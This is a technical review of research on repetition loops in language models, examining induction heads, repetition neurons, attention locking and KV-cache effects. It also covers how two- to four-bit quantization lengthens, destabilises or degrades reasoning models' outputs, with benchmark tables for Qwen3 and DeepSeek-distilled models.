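*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested what happens when training suppresses this kind of copying. The models had to predict the next token in 1,000 sequences of random tokens that had begun to repeat. Their accuracy was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's, and 89 percent lower when the training suppressed copying more aggressively. The test did not measure how often the models loop.

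### Weakening and removing induction heads

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* that weakening induction heads reduces repetition, as would be expected if these heads sustain loops. The paper has since been withdrawn, but its theory still appears in later work, including the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026).

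Wang and colleagues asked models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models often went far past the requested number. To find the induction heads, the researchers ran each model on a text with a token to copy, and again on a text where a random token replaced it. They then inserted the activation of one head from the intact run into the altered run and measured how much of the correct token's logit came back:

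I = (patched logit − altered logit) / (intact logit − altered logit)

A head with I = 0.1 restores a tenth of the difference. The top 2 percent of heads were classed as induction heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, these heads' share of the total importance rose sharply during requested repetition but stayed low on ordinary benchmark questions. This is weak evidence for the theory, because heads selected for their importance in copying should account for much of the importance in any copying task.

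The proposed remedy divides the output of the induction heads by log(t + 2), where t is the generation step. According to the paper's text, the model then followed requested counts of up to 512. But one of the paper's tables lists 118.9 copies for a request of 512, which suggests that the model stopped much too early. Halving the heads' output did not stop the runaway repetition. If the logarithm is natural, the remedy reduces the output by more than half from the sixth step on, so the difference in results may come from the size of the reduction rather than from how the reduction changes over time.

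An independent project described on the forum LessWrong found the opposite effect. Removing the top six induction heads from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) raised a measure of local repetition by 0.31 on average, while removing randomly chosen other heads lowered it by 0.02. For example, after "The capital of India is", the intact model's top prediction was "home", but the model without those six heads predicted "India". The measure counts how many tokens recur within short windows, so it does not show how often the model loops.

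The effect peaked with about four heads removed and declined as more were removed, possibly because the output became too incoherent to repeat anything. It also appeared in GPT-2 medium but was smaller. Restoring the original activations removed nearly all the added repetition, which confirms that the intervention caused it but does not explain how missing heads lead to repetition.

The two results are compatible if induction heads can both sustain copying that is already under way and supply information from the context that helps a model continue normally. Without that information, other components may cause the model to repeat words. Neither experiment removed the heads during a spontaneous loop, which would test more directly whether the loop depends on them.

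### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui looked for the cause of repetition in the feed-forward parts of the network. Here, a neuron is one of the numbers the activation function produces in the middle of a feed-forward part. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Gemma-2B has 294,912 neurons in 18 layers.

In the 1,000 repetitive texts they had collected from each model, the researchers defined the onset of repetition as the point where the repeated sequence starts for the second time. They then averaged each neuron's activation over the 30 tokens before the onset, aₙ, and over the 30 tokens from the onset on, āₙ. A neuron's score is the difference:

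Δₙ = āₙ − aₙ

Only a few neurons had very high scores, and Hiraoka and Inui call the highest-scoring ones repetition neurons. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued. In all four models they studied, three English and one Japanese, the last layer contained the most repetition neurons, with a second peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repeated patterns and those in the last layer make the model copy them, but they did not test the two groups separately.

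A high score shows only that a neuron is more active during repetition. To test whether the repetition neurons help cause it, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new repetitive texts from each model and set those neurons to zero from the point where repetition began. This removed repetition from up to 25 percent of the texts, and from up to 35 percent with the best settings. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons had less effect. In one example, Gemma-2B listed features of a home and then repeated "The driveway?" without end. With its top 600 repetition neurons zeroed, it wrote ordinary sentences about the home instead.

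The neurons therefore contribute to repetition, but most loops continued without them. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem to these neurons and do not explain the rest. That figure depends on how many neurons they switched off and how, and other paths through the network may have sustained the remaining loops.

In the reverse experiment, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 texts without repetition from each model and added 1.0 to the activations of the repetition neurons from the 51st token on. The more neurons they activated, the more texts became repetitive. Activating randomly chosen neurons also made many texts repetitive, though fewer than activating the repetition neurons did. The researchers tentatively suggest that factors such as unstable hidden states also contribute to repetition.

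This control matters for every experiment in which researchers disturb a network and observe a loop, because a disturbance can cause loops even when it has no special connection to repetition. The loops alone therefore don't prove that the chosen neurons control repetition. Only the loops beyond those caused by disturbing random neurons suggest that the repetition neurons have a special role.

Even that difference may partly reflect the strength of the intervention. The researchers added the same amount to each neuron's activation, but neurons contribute vectors of different lengths, so the same change can disturb the residual stream by different amounts. A stricter control would match the size of that disturbance. Activating the repetition neurons also badly impaired the models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded 100 in Gemma-2B with 500 neurons activated and in LLaMA-3.2-3B with 800.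 Zeroing the neurons did much less harm in the English models, so those results are easier to interpret.

### Do the neurons depend on induction heads?

The copying signal from induction heads may activate the repetition neurons. To look for a connection, Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers where the heads and neurons occur. In Gemma-2B, the two shared two peaks, but the largest peak was in layer 14 for induction heads and layer 18 for repetition neurons. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the locations did not align strongly. Some early peaks of repetition neurons coincided instead with "self-finding heads", which attend to earlier copies of the current token, not to the tokens that followed those copies.

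Heads and neurons could still be connected despite the weak alignment, because neurons that respond to a head's output can be in any later layer. The gap in Gemma-2B would fit such a chain from heads to neurons. Changing both components is a stronger test. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) studied the removal of repetition neurons and induction heads, separately and together, and found that the neurons' effect on in-context learning depends on the depth of their layer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* cites the study as showing that repetition neurons often amplify copying signals from induction heads.

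If the neurons also support in-context learning, switching them off to prevent loops could make a model worse at following examples in its prompt.

### Repetition features

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also break activations down into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a large set of fixed directions:

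x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength. Training encourages only a few features to be active for any given input, which often makes the features easier to interpret.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders to look for repetition features in three models. To choose the layers, they used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how strongly each layer favoured "Jack" over an alternative such as "Jackson". They then strengthened each feature in the selected layers by adding its direction to the activations. They classed it as a repetition feature if the output's repetition score reached 0.4, a threshold based on human judgments, and as a common feature otherwise.

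The table gives average scores for questions that ask for lists, which are especially prone to repetition. The researchers changed all the repetition features in the given layer at once, or strengthened an equal number of common features.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Repetition features strengthened | Common features strengthened | Repetition features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
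| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The common features hardly changed the score, which seems to conflict with Hiraoka and Inui's random-neuron control, but the two studies chose their controls differently. Yao and colleagues used features that had already produced little repetition on their own. Hiraoka and Inui chose their control neurons at random, and they selected repetition neurons by their activity, not by the effect of activating them. The table therefore doesn't show that a random disturbance of the same size would fail to make a model repeat itself.

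Switching the repetition features off is a more informative test, because they were not selected for that effect. Doing so lowered the repetition scores for lists but had little effect on simple factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the score on those questions fell from 0.18 to 0.17. The score counts every recurring word, so a lower value may not mean fewer loops.

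Features that appeared on more than one set of questions were mostly related to names, times and mathematics. They may differ in kind from repetition neurons, whose activity rises as the text repeats. Strengthening a feature for names could make a model repeat names by constantly promoting them, even if the feature plays no part in detecting repetition.

### Different mechanisms behind the same loop

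The same repeated text can come from different internal processes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting the same loop from Pythia models. They took 16,000 sentences from the Pile, cut each one after 50 characters and let the model continue with greedy decoding. With Pythia-1.4b, 82 percent of the continuations became repetitive. The prompts that led to these loops formed the natural condition. For the in-context condition, they prompted the model with two copies of the sequence it had repeated, and it continued with the same repeated tokens as in the natural condition.

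In the natural condition, the model gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the start. In the in-context condition, the probabilities were low at first, rose sharply around the second cycle, and became similar to those in the natural condition in later cycles. Part of the early difference comes from the design, because the natural prompts were chosen for leading into the loop, whereas the in-context prompts begin with the sequence out of its original context. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes in-context repetition as highly confident, which fits only the later cycles.

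Mahaut and Franzon also trained a linear mapping from each attention head's output to the vocabulary, and used it to estimate how much the head favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely token outside it. Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, favoured the loop in both conditions. In the natural condition, their contribution jumped at cycle 2, when the context contained enough copies for in-context copying. This may be because the model first produces a repetition for other reasons, and the copying heads start contributing once the repetition is in the text.

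Other heads differed between the conditions. A head in layer 8 promoted the loop only in the natural condition, and a head in layer 10 did so mainly in the in-context condition. Many heads contributed a little to natural loops, and none counteracted them significantly. In the in-context loops, most heads had almost no effect, and a few counteracted the loop more strongly with each cycle. In Pythia-70m, the same two heads were important in both conditions, so the difference between conditions may depend on model size. The researchers are cautious about their results for Pythia-6.9b, which they ran at reduced precision.

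Mahaut and Franzon intervened on decoding by using nucleus sampling with a range of probability thresholds. When the prompt contained several copies of the text, in-context loops kept repeating nearly the same text even at high thresholds. Natural loops also kept repeating, but they switched to a different text more often. In one natural loop, the prompt asked for a free download of a film, and sampling changed which film title the model repeated.

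This difference supports the idea of separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show which heads are necessary, because the researchers did not switch any off and a loop might continue without a head that favours it. The many small contributions in the natural condition would still help explain why removing repetition neurons stopped only some loops in Hiraoka and Inui's experiment.

### Attention locked onto recent text

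Xu and colleagues propose in *LoopGuard* that a loop could stay stable for thousands of tokens because some attention heads lock onto a short stretch of recent, repetitive text. Their main theoretical argument uses rotary position embeddings, a common way to give a model information about word order.

A rotary embedding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair j has its own speed of rotation, ωⱼ. The attention score between a query at position t and a key at position i is then

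s(t, i) = Σⱼ qₜ⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ R(ωⱼ(t − i)) kᵢ⁽ʲ⁾

where R is a rotation by the given angle. Apart from the contents of the query and the key, the score depends only on the distance t − i between them.

Now suppose that the model repeats a sequence of P tokens. One full cycle later, the current token and the token two places back are the same as before, and so is the distance between them. If the query and the key are also nearly the same, the score hardly changes:

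s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

With P = 3, for example, the score of token 103 for token 101 is close to the score of token 100 for token 98. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the difference, which shrinks as the queries and keys become more similar from one cycle to the next. If attention stays within the repetitive stretch, the head combines nearly the same values with nearly the same weights and gives nearly the same output. The model then produces the next repeated token and adds that token's key and value to the cache.

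The argument assumes that queries and keys are already almost periodic and that attention is already concentrated on the recent text. It therefore explains how a loop can persist once it has formed, but not how it begins. For the loop to be stable, small deviations from it must also shrink over time, at least near the loop. Xu and colleagues state this as a condition and do not measure it in a model.

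Loops also do not require rotary embeddings. GPT-2 uses a learned vector for each absolute position instead, and it loops readily. The derivation shows why rotary scores do not disturb a periodic pattern, but it does not show that they cause one.

The direct evidence for locked heads is a set of attention maps from selected heads in layers 16 and 20 to 22. The maps show narrow vertical stripes, which Xu and colleagues compare to barcodes. If the maps use the usual layout, with attended tokens along the horizontal axis, a vertical stripe means that many successive tokens attend to the same position. An induction head would produce diagonal lines, because the position it copies from moves forward by one with each new token. The locked heads may therefore be doing something other than induction. The researchers show only example maps and do not report how common the pattern is. They also did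 not test whether the loops stop when these heads are switched off.

### What the cache adds

Xu and colleagues also argue that the KV cache stabilizes loops by preserving the repetitive keys and values. However, the cache cannot be an independent cause when the model is intact and the cache is complete, because the model would compute the same entries again from the text, apart from small numerical differences. Discarding the cache and recomputing it would therefore leave the loop in place. The cache can have an independent effect when it contains corrupted entries or when software removes some of them.

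To save memory, some methods, such as H2O, keep only the cache entries that have received the most attention. During a loop, attention concentrates on the repeated tokens, so H2O may keep those and discard the more varied text that could lead the model out of the loop. The remaining cache is then more repetitive, which concentrates attention further. StreamingLLM instead keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, regardless of how much attention they receive.

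Xu and colleagues compared both methods with a full cache. On prompts that asked for structured data, every run looped under all three, so those results could not show an increase in loops. Prompts that asked a model to keep revising its own interpretation of a story left a little more room for differences:

| Cache | Qwen3-1.7B, runs that loop | Llama3.2-1B, runs that loop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.5% | 94.7% |
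| StreamingLLM | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| H2O | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The order fits the proposed feedback, but the differences are small. H2O and StreamingLLM could keep only 1,024 tokens, while the prompts averaged 5,376, so both lost most of the prompt. Comparing them with each other is therefore the better test of whether selecting by attention makes loops worse. H2O looped more often than StreamingLLM by 2.6 and 1.6 percentage points, or about five and three prompts out of 200. Its output was also more compressible with both models and both kinds of prompt, which suggests more severe repetition. A test with prompts that loop less often under a full cache could show the size of the effect more clearly.

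In many models, heads place a large share of their attention on the first token, called an attention sink, even when it carries little useful information. Concentrated attention is therefore not always a sign of a loop. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a circuit responsible for these sinks and shows that long repetitions disrupt it. The paper studies a failure in which a model that should repeat a single word drifts into unrelated text. Very long repetition can therefore also push a model out of a repeated pattern, even when there are many copies to attend to.

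### How well the findings fit together

The studies agree most on what happens after the first few copies. Repetition neurons become more active as copies accumulate, and the copying heads in Mahaut and Franzon's natural loops contribute most once the context contains two copies. Both findings are consistent with ordinary generation producing a repetition that copying components then help to continue. LoopGuard's derivation applies later, when queries and keys have settled into a nearly constant cycle.

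The evidence is less consistent about which components are necessary. Switching off repetition neurons or features reduces repetition, but most loops continued in the neuron experiments. The evidence on induction heads is mixed and comes from a withdrawn paper and a small independent project. The measures of repetition also range from exact repeated sequences to any recurring word, so some of the results may appear to conflict because they concern different kinds of repetition.

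These experiments used intact models or models that the researchers disturbed on purpose. The same copying heads and neurons might sustain loops in a model with rounded weights or corrupted activations, because the repeated text would activate them in the same way. The random-neuron control also leaves open the possibility that the disturbance itself keeps the model repeating. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the looping text to an intact copy of the model with a freshly computed cache. If the intact copy continued the loop, the text alone would be enough to sustain it. Otherwise, the loop would depend at least partly on the altered values.

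## What does low-precision storage do to generation?

With four-bit weights, reasoning models usually generate text much as they did before quantization. With two or three bits, many write far longer outputs, repeat themselves and fail to finish, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the rounding method.

### Qwen3 with two-bit weights

Alimaskina and colleagues compared the full chains of thought, or reasoning traces, of the 16-bit Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with those of W4A16 and W2A16 versions made with GPTQ. The nine benchmarks were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (competition-style mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), and PIQA, StrategyQA and WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning). The models could generate up to 32,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers used the same prompts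 and answer-extraction program at every precision wherever they could.

That program can extract an answer from a trace that never ends, so accuracy should be reported with the share of outputs in which the model closes its reasoning section. Some of the results are below.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, two-bit | Two-bit outputs that close their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
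| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Easy | 94.3% | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96.1% | 52.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, WinoGrande | 81.3% | 52.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The smaller model degraded far more. On GSM8K it still answered 52.7 percent of the questions correctly, but it closed its reasoning in only 27.1 percent of outputs. At least a quarter of its outputs therefore had a correct answer inside an unclosed trace, and a user might never have received that answer as a final reply. Its WinoGrande score of 52.4 percent is close to guessing, since each question has two options. On GPQA-Diamond, which has four options, the two-bit 8B model scored 17.2 percent. Guessing would give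 25 percent, and the score is presumably lower because outputs without a readable answer count as wrong.

### No answer, or no end

Alimaskina and colleagues sort the looping outputs by whether a readable answer appeared before the loop. An output with such an answer is a commitment failure, and one without is a path-finding failure, in which the model keeps exploring an approach that leads nowhere. The readable answer can be wrong, so a commitment failure does not imply that the model solved the problem.

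Both failures became more common at two bits. Qwen3-32B looped mainly on the harder benchmarks (AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond). Qwen3-8B looped on almost every benchmark, with high rates even on GSM8K, PIQA and WinoGrande.

For each combination of model and benchmark, the researchers then compared the change in accuracy between 16 and two bits with the change in each property of the traces. The correlation was −0.85 for the loop rate, −0.83 for the share of outputs that hit the length limit and −0.73 for the length of the reasoning, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. This does not establish that loops cause wrong answers, since a model that can no longer solve a problem may both loop and answer wrongly. The data also come from only two models, and Qwen3-8B both looped more and lost more accuracy, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two.

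Less intuitively, the more accuracy a model lost on a benchmark, the earlier its first readable answer tended to appear than in the 16-bit version (correlation +0.70). This could be a selection effect. An output without a readable answer has no time of first answer, so the average may leave out problems on which the two-bit model never produced one.

### Four patterns of degradation

Alimaskina and colleagues group 17 of the 18 combinations by accuracy loss and the share of closed traces, leaving out Qwen3-8B on AIME 2026. The table gives each group's averages, with speeds for one sequence at a time.

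| Group | Combinations | Accuracy, 16-bit and two-bit | Closed traces, two-bit | Mean length in tokens, 16-bit and two-bit | Speed relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bit-stable | 3 | 95.3%, 93.7% | 99.8% | 861, 1,027 | 2.59 |
| Precision-sensitive | 3 | 87.0%, 79.7% | 99.2% | 396, 738 | 1.63 |
| Process-degraded | 8 | 85.8%, 63.0% | 65.0% | 1,792, 12,222 | 0.23 |
| Collapse | 3 | 73.8%, 17.0% | 40.5% | 9,111, 24,978 | 0.44 |

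Under two-bit rounding, Qwen3-32B lost 11.0 points on WinoGrande but closed nearly all its traces. It finished normally but got more facts or commonsense links wrong, so that result is precision-sensitive. Qwen3-8B lost 9.2 points on ARC-Easy and left about one trace in seven open, so that result is process-degraded. The precision-sensitive group shows that the rounding can produce ordinary wrong answers with hardly any loss of control over the output.

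The group depends on the model as well as the task. MATH-500 is in the process-degraded group for Qwen3-32B but in the collapse group for Qwen3-8B, which was not stable on any benchmark. Consistent with this grouping, a short plan written by the 16-bit model raised accuracy most in the process-degraded group.

### Slower answers from faster tokens

Two-bit weights speed up each token because the processor has less data to load from memory. When they generated one sequence at a time, the two-bit Qwen3-8B produced 1.62 times as many tokens per second as the original, and the two-bit Qwen3-32B 3.04 times as many. The time for a whole answer also depends on its length:

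speedup = (ratio of tokens per second) / (ratio of output lengths)

In the process-degraded group, the mean length rose by a factor of 6.8. Six of the group's eight combinations involve Qwen3-8B, for which the formula gives 1.62 / 6.8 = 0.24, close to the reported 0.23. The two-bit models in this group therefore took more than four times as long as the originals.

When a processor handles eight sequences together, they share the time spent loading the weights, so rounding saves less time per token. In this setting, two-bit models in the precision-sensitive group ran at 0.90 times the original speed, even though they closed almost every trace. A few very long outputs seem to be responsible, since the group's median length fell from 333 to 283 tokens while the mean nearly doubled. In the process-degraded group, the median rose from 1,380 to 11,964 tokens, so very long outputs had become typical.

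### Why short length limits hide loops

Alimaskina and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The 16-bit model became more accurate as the limit rose, but the two-bit model's accuracy stayed nearly flat while its outputs grew much longer.

To measure how much of an output comes after the model already has an answer, they use the normalized commit gap

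g = (L − t) / L

where L is the length of the trace and t the position of the first readable answer. Suppose a model gives its answer at token 3,000 and then repeats it without end. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, g is 0.25 and the output looks fairly normal. With a limit of 32,000, g is 0.91. The extracted answer is the same in both cases, but the second output costs eight times as many tokens. For the 16-bit model the gap shrank as the limit rose, and for the two-bit model it grew sharply.

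Repetition also tends to come late. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) counted repeated tokens in the outputs of Qwen3-1.7B just after its conversion to two bits. Repeated tokens made up 6.7 percent of the first 4,000 tokens and 21.1 percent of those beyond token 8,000. The second figure covers only outputs longer than 8,000 tokens, many of which may already have been looping, so the rise does not show that every output becomes more repetitive with time.

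A benchmark that requires no generation can miss the problem completely. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantized three small Qwen3 models and then trained them to imitate the originals on a fixed set of texts. One version averaged 2.79 bits per weight, with half of the weight groups at four bits and half at 1.58 bits (three levels, since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). Another averaged 1.88 bits.

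On nine question sets scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to given options, the quantized models kept 86 percent of the original performance. When they had to write answers, they kept 56 percent on GSM8K, 27 percent on MATH-500 and 16 percent on AMC23, another set of competition problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the length of the answers, since every token a model writes can take it further from the texts it trained on. The harder tests also have longer answers, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate. One comparison that supports the length explanation is with MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The models kept about as much of their performance on it as on GSM8K, and the original models' answers to both average about 130 tokens.

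### How far the Qwen3 results reach

Changing the decoding settings noticeably improved only the model that still partly worked. On MATH-500, switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised the two-bit Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and shortened its mean output from 10,248 to 7,325 tokens. The two-bit Qwen3-8B scored 16.0 percent with greedy decoding and 17.2 percent at 0.6, and over 90 percent of its outputs ran to the token limit at either setting.

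The 8B results also show a weakness of the closing rate as a measure, since a model can evidently close its reasoning section and still fail to stop in its final answer. At a temperature of 0.6, 93.4 percent of the outputs hit the limit, yet 23.6 percent had closed their reasoning section. If both figures describe the same run, at least 17 percent of the outputs did both.

All these results come from one model family, one style of quantization and, in most cases, a single run. Alimaskina and colleagues used ready-made quantized models and acknowledge that newer methods might avoid some of the failures. Later comparisons support that caution, since other models and rounding methods gave very different results at the same nominal precision.

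### Four-bit and three-bit models

In an appendix, Alimaskina and colleagues tested W4A4 with NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit floating-point format. Average accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 86.2 to 85.3 percent for Qwen3-32B, with most of the loss on harder tests such as AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Both models still closed almost all their traces. This suggests that rounding activations to four bits does not necessarily destabilize the output, although the appendix does not include loop rates.

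*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared more settings, testing seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on five benchmarks. For the four Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the best method in each case changed average accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Setting | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit weights | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
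| Three-bit weights | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Four-bit KV cache | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Three-bit KV cache | −11.0 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Four-bit weights, activations and cache | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

Losses were largest for small models and on hard problems. When the 32B model ran at four bits throughout, it lost 4.2 points on AIME problems and none on GSM8K.

Liu and colleagues found that quantized models, especially the smallest, produced longer outputs with three-bit weights or with four bits throughout. They write in their abstract that quantized models do not produce longer outputs, but their detailed results support this only for milder settings, including four-bit weights, a four-bit cache and eight bits throughout.

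In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five of the same models to examine what fills the longer outputs. AWQ, which gives extra protection to the weights that matter most, had the strongest effect. On MATH-500, three-bit AWQ cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and lengthened its mean trace from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With three-bit GPTQ, the same model reached 71.6 percent accuracy with a mean trace of 6,800 tokens.

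GPT-5 then sorted the wrong answers, after its instructions were adjusted until it agreed with human labels more than 95 percent of the time. In an overthinking error, the model reaches the right answer but does not give it at the end. The original 1.5B model made 19 such errors on the 500 problems, and the three-bit AWQ version made 139. Overthinking errors rose from 26 to 52 percent of all errors. Overthinking resembles commitment failure, except that the abandoned answer has to be correct. It is not necessarily a loop, because the model may keep starting new lines of reasoning.

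To find where the rounded model departs from the original, Lotfi and colleagues gave both the same text and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence at every position:

D = Σᵥ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the quantized model give to token v. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. It was largest where the original model was already uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The tokens that the quantized model generated where D was high included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. D was close to zero at mathematical symbols.

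Part of that correlation follows from the formula. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small error δ in one logit gives a divergence of about p(1 − p)δ²/2. The same error produces about 25 times as much divergence at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The correlation shows that a distortion in the logits affects the choice of token more when the model is uncertain, not that rounding distorts the logits more. Lotfi and colleagues offer the argument as intuition for overthinking, not as a complete causal explanation.

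Across 28 combinations of model and quantization, larger losses of accuracy usually came with larger increases in trace length. In one exception, three-bit AWQ lowered the average accuracy of the distilled Llama 8B model from 61.3 to 46.8 percent but lengthened its mean trace only from 9,600 to 10,100 tokens.

### The same number of bits, different results

The number of bits is a poor guide to what a model will do. On MATH-500, Zheng and colleagues obtained accuracies between 1.5 and 90.6 percent from Qwen3-8B with two-bit weights, compared with 95.5 percent at full precision. GPTQ gave the lowest figure, and AutoRound, another method that works without lengthy retraining, gave 34.0 percent. Four methods that train the model with the rounding in place gave 75.0 percent or more. Alimaskina and colleagues measured 17.2 percent with their two-bit GPTQ version of the same model, so even the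 same method can give very different results depending on its calibration and settings.

Loop rates can vary just as much at a fixed precision. After the imitation training, the 2.79-bit Qwen3-0.6B ended 70 percent of its MATH-500 outputs in a repeated sequence of eight words or tokens. Chen and colleagues then trained it further on its own outputs, with feedback from a full-precision teacher, and the rate fell to 17 percent with the weights still at 2.79 bits. The teacher in this case was the larger Qwen3-1.7B, so some of the gain may come from better instruction rather than from repairing the effects of rounding.

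Very large models seem to tolerate coarse weights better. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, using a dynamic method that keeps selected weights at higher precision. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks was 83.1 percent for the original, 84.8 percent at an average of 2.51 bits and 78.7 percent at 1.58 bits, with no clear point of collapse. The slight gain at 2.51 bits means little, since they ran these versions only once and the AIME test has 30 problems. The smaller models distilled from R1 lost more accuracy with three-bit GPTQ. The average fell from 81.8 to 72.6 percent for the 70B Llama model and from 65.2 to 47.8 percent for the 8B model.

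The effect of rounding also depends on where it is applied. Zhang and colleagues report that rounding a single matrix in the feed-forward part of the last layer to three bits cut the average accuracy of a distilled model by 16.3 percent. Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons in the last layer, but neither group tested whether rounding affects those neurons.

### Rounding the KV cache

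A rounded cache differs from rounded weights in that the error is attached to particular earlier tokens. If rounding changes the key of one token by a vector e, its attention score changes by

δ = q·e / √d

and its share of attention, before the shares are rescaled to add up to one, changes by a factor of exp(δ). A score error of 0.5 thus raises that factor to 1.65. An error in a value vector has a simpler effect, since the head adds it to its output in proportion to the attention that the token receives.

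Liu and colleagues found that a four-bit cache lowered the accuracy of the 14B and 32B models by less than one point, even on AIME problems, where the outputs run to more than 10,000 tokens. Output lengths also stayed close to those of the 16-bit models. The accuracy of the two smallest Qwen models depended heavily on the rounding method. With QuaRot, which rotates the vectors before rounding them, a four-bit cache lowered the 7B model's average accuracy from 63.3 to 6.3 percent and the 1.5B model's from 48.7 to 2.5 percent. With a simplified version of another method, KVQuant, the same models averaged 61.6 and 47.4 percent.

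Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to unusually large biases, which are constants that these two models add when they compute keys and values. The biases widen the range of numbers that the rounding has to cover. Their version of KVQuant avoids the problem by rounding the numbers before adding the biases. A model with 2.5 percent accuracy has stopped working, but we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether it was looping.

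Low precision can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to repetition. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when their cache is stored in fewer bits. They gave 1,894 prompts to eleven instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. The precision at which refusals began to disappear differed by as much as four bits between model families, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no single bit width is safe for all models.

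Perplexity can miss such a change because it is the exponential of the average loss over many tokens. A 3 percent rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise of only about 0.03 in average loss. The average would rise by that much if one token in a hundred became much harder to predict, with a loss 3 units higher, and the other 99 stayed the same. A refusal may depend on just a few tokens at the start of a reply, and the onset of a loop can also depend on a few tokens. Perplexity on an existing text also does not measure how the model continues from its own output.

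The number format matters as well as the number of bits. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, storing the cache in the eight-bit floating-point format e5m2 changed 30.3 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals, roughly 150 times the rate under simulated uniform eight-bit rounding. The format uses five bits for the exponent and only two for the fraction, so the only values it can represent between 1 and 2 are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

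There is comparatively little evidence that a rounded cache causes loops. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and length, and the refusal study measured a different failure. Measuring how often a model loops when only the cache precision changes would test this directly.

### Comparing with the unquantized model

Reasoning models can loop even at full precision, so a full-precision baseline is essential before attributing a loop to quantization. Pipis and colleagues note that these models' training data contain cyclic steps such as backtracking and reflection, and they found little looping in several ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled 1.5B model that degraded most in Liu and Lotfi's tests loops in most of its greedy answers without any quantization.

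Chen and colleagues compared the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B with a 2.79-bit version. Under greedy decoding on 200 MATH-500 problems, 12 percent of the 16-bit model's outputs ended in repetition, compared with 70 percent for the 2.79-bit version. The share that ran out of tokens rose from 27 to 95 percent. On GSM8K, repetition rose from 2 to 30 percent. Most of the repetition therefore appeared only in the quantized model. That model had also gone through imitation training, so the difference measures the combined effect of rounding and retraining.

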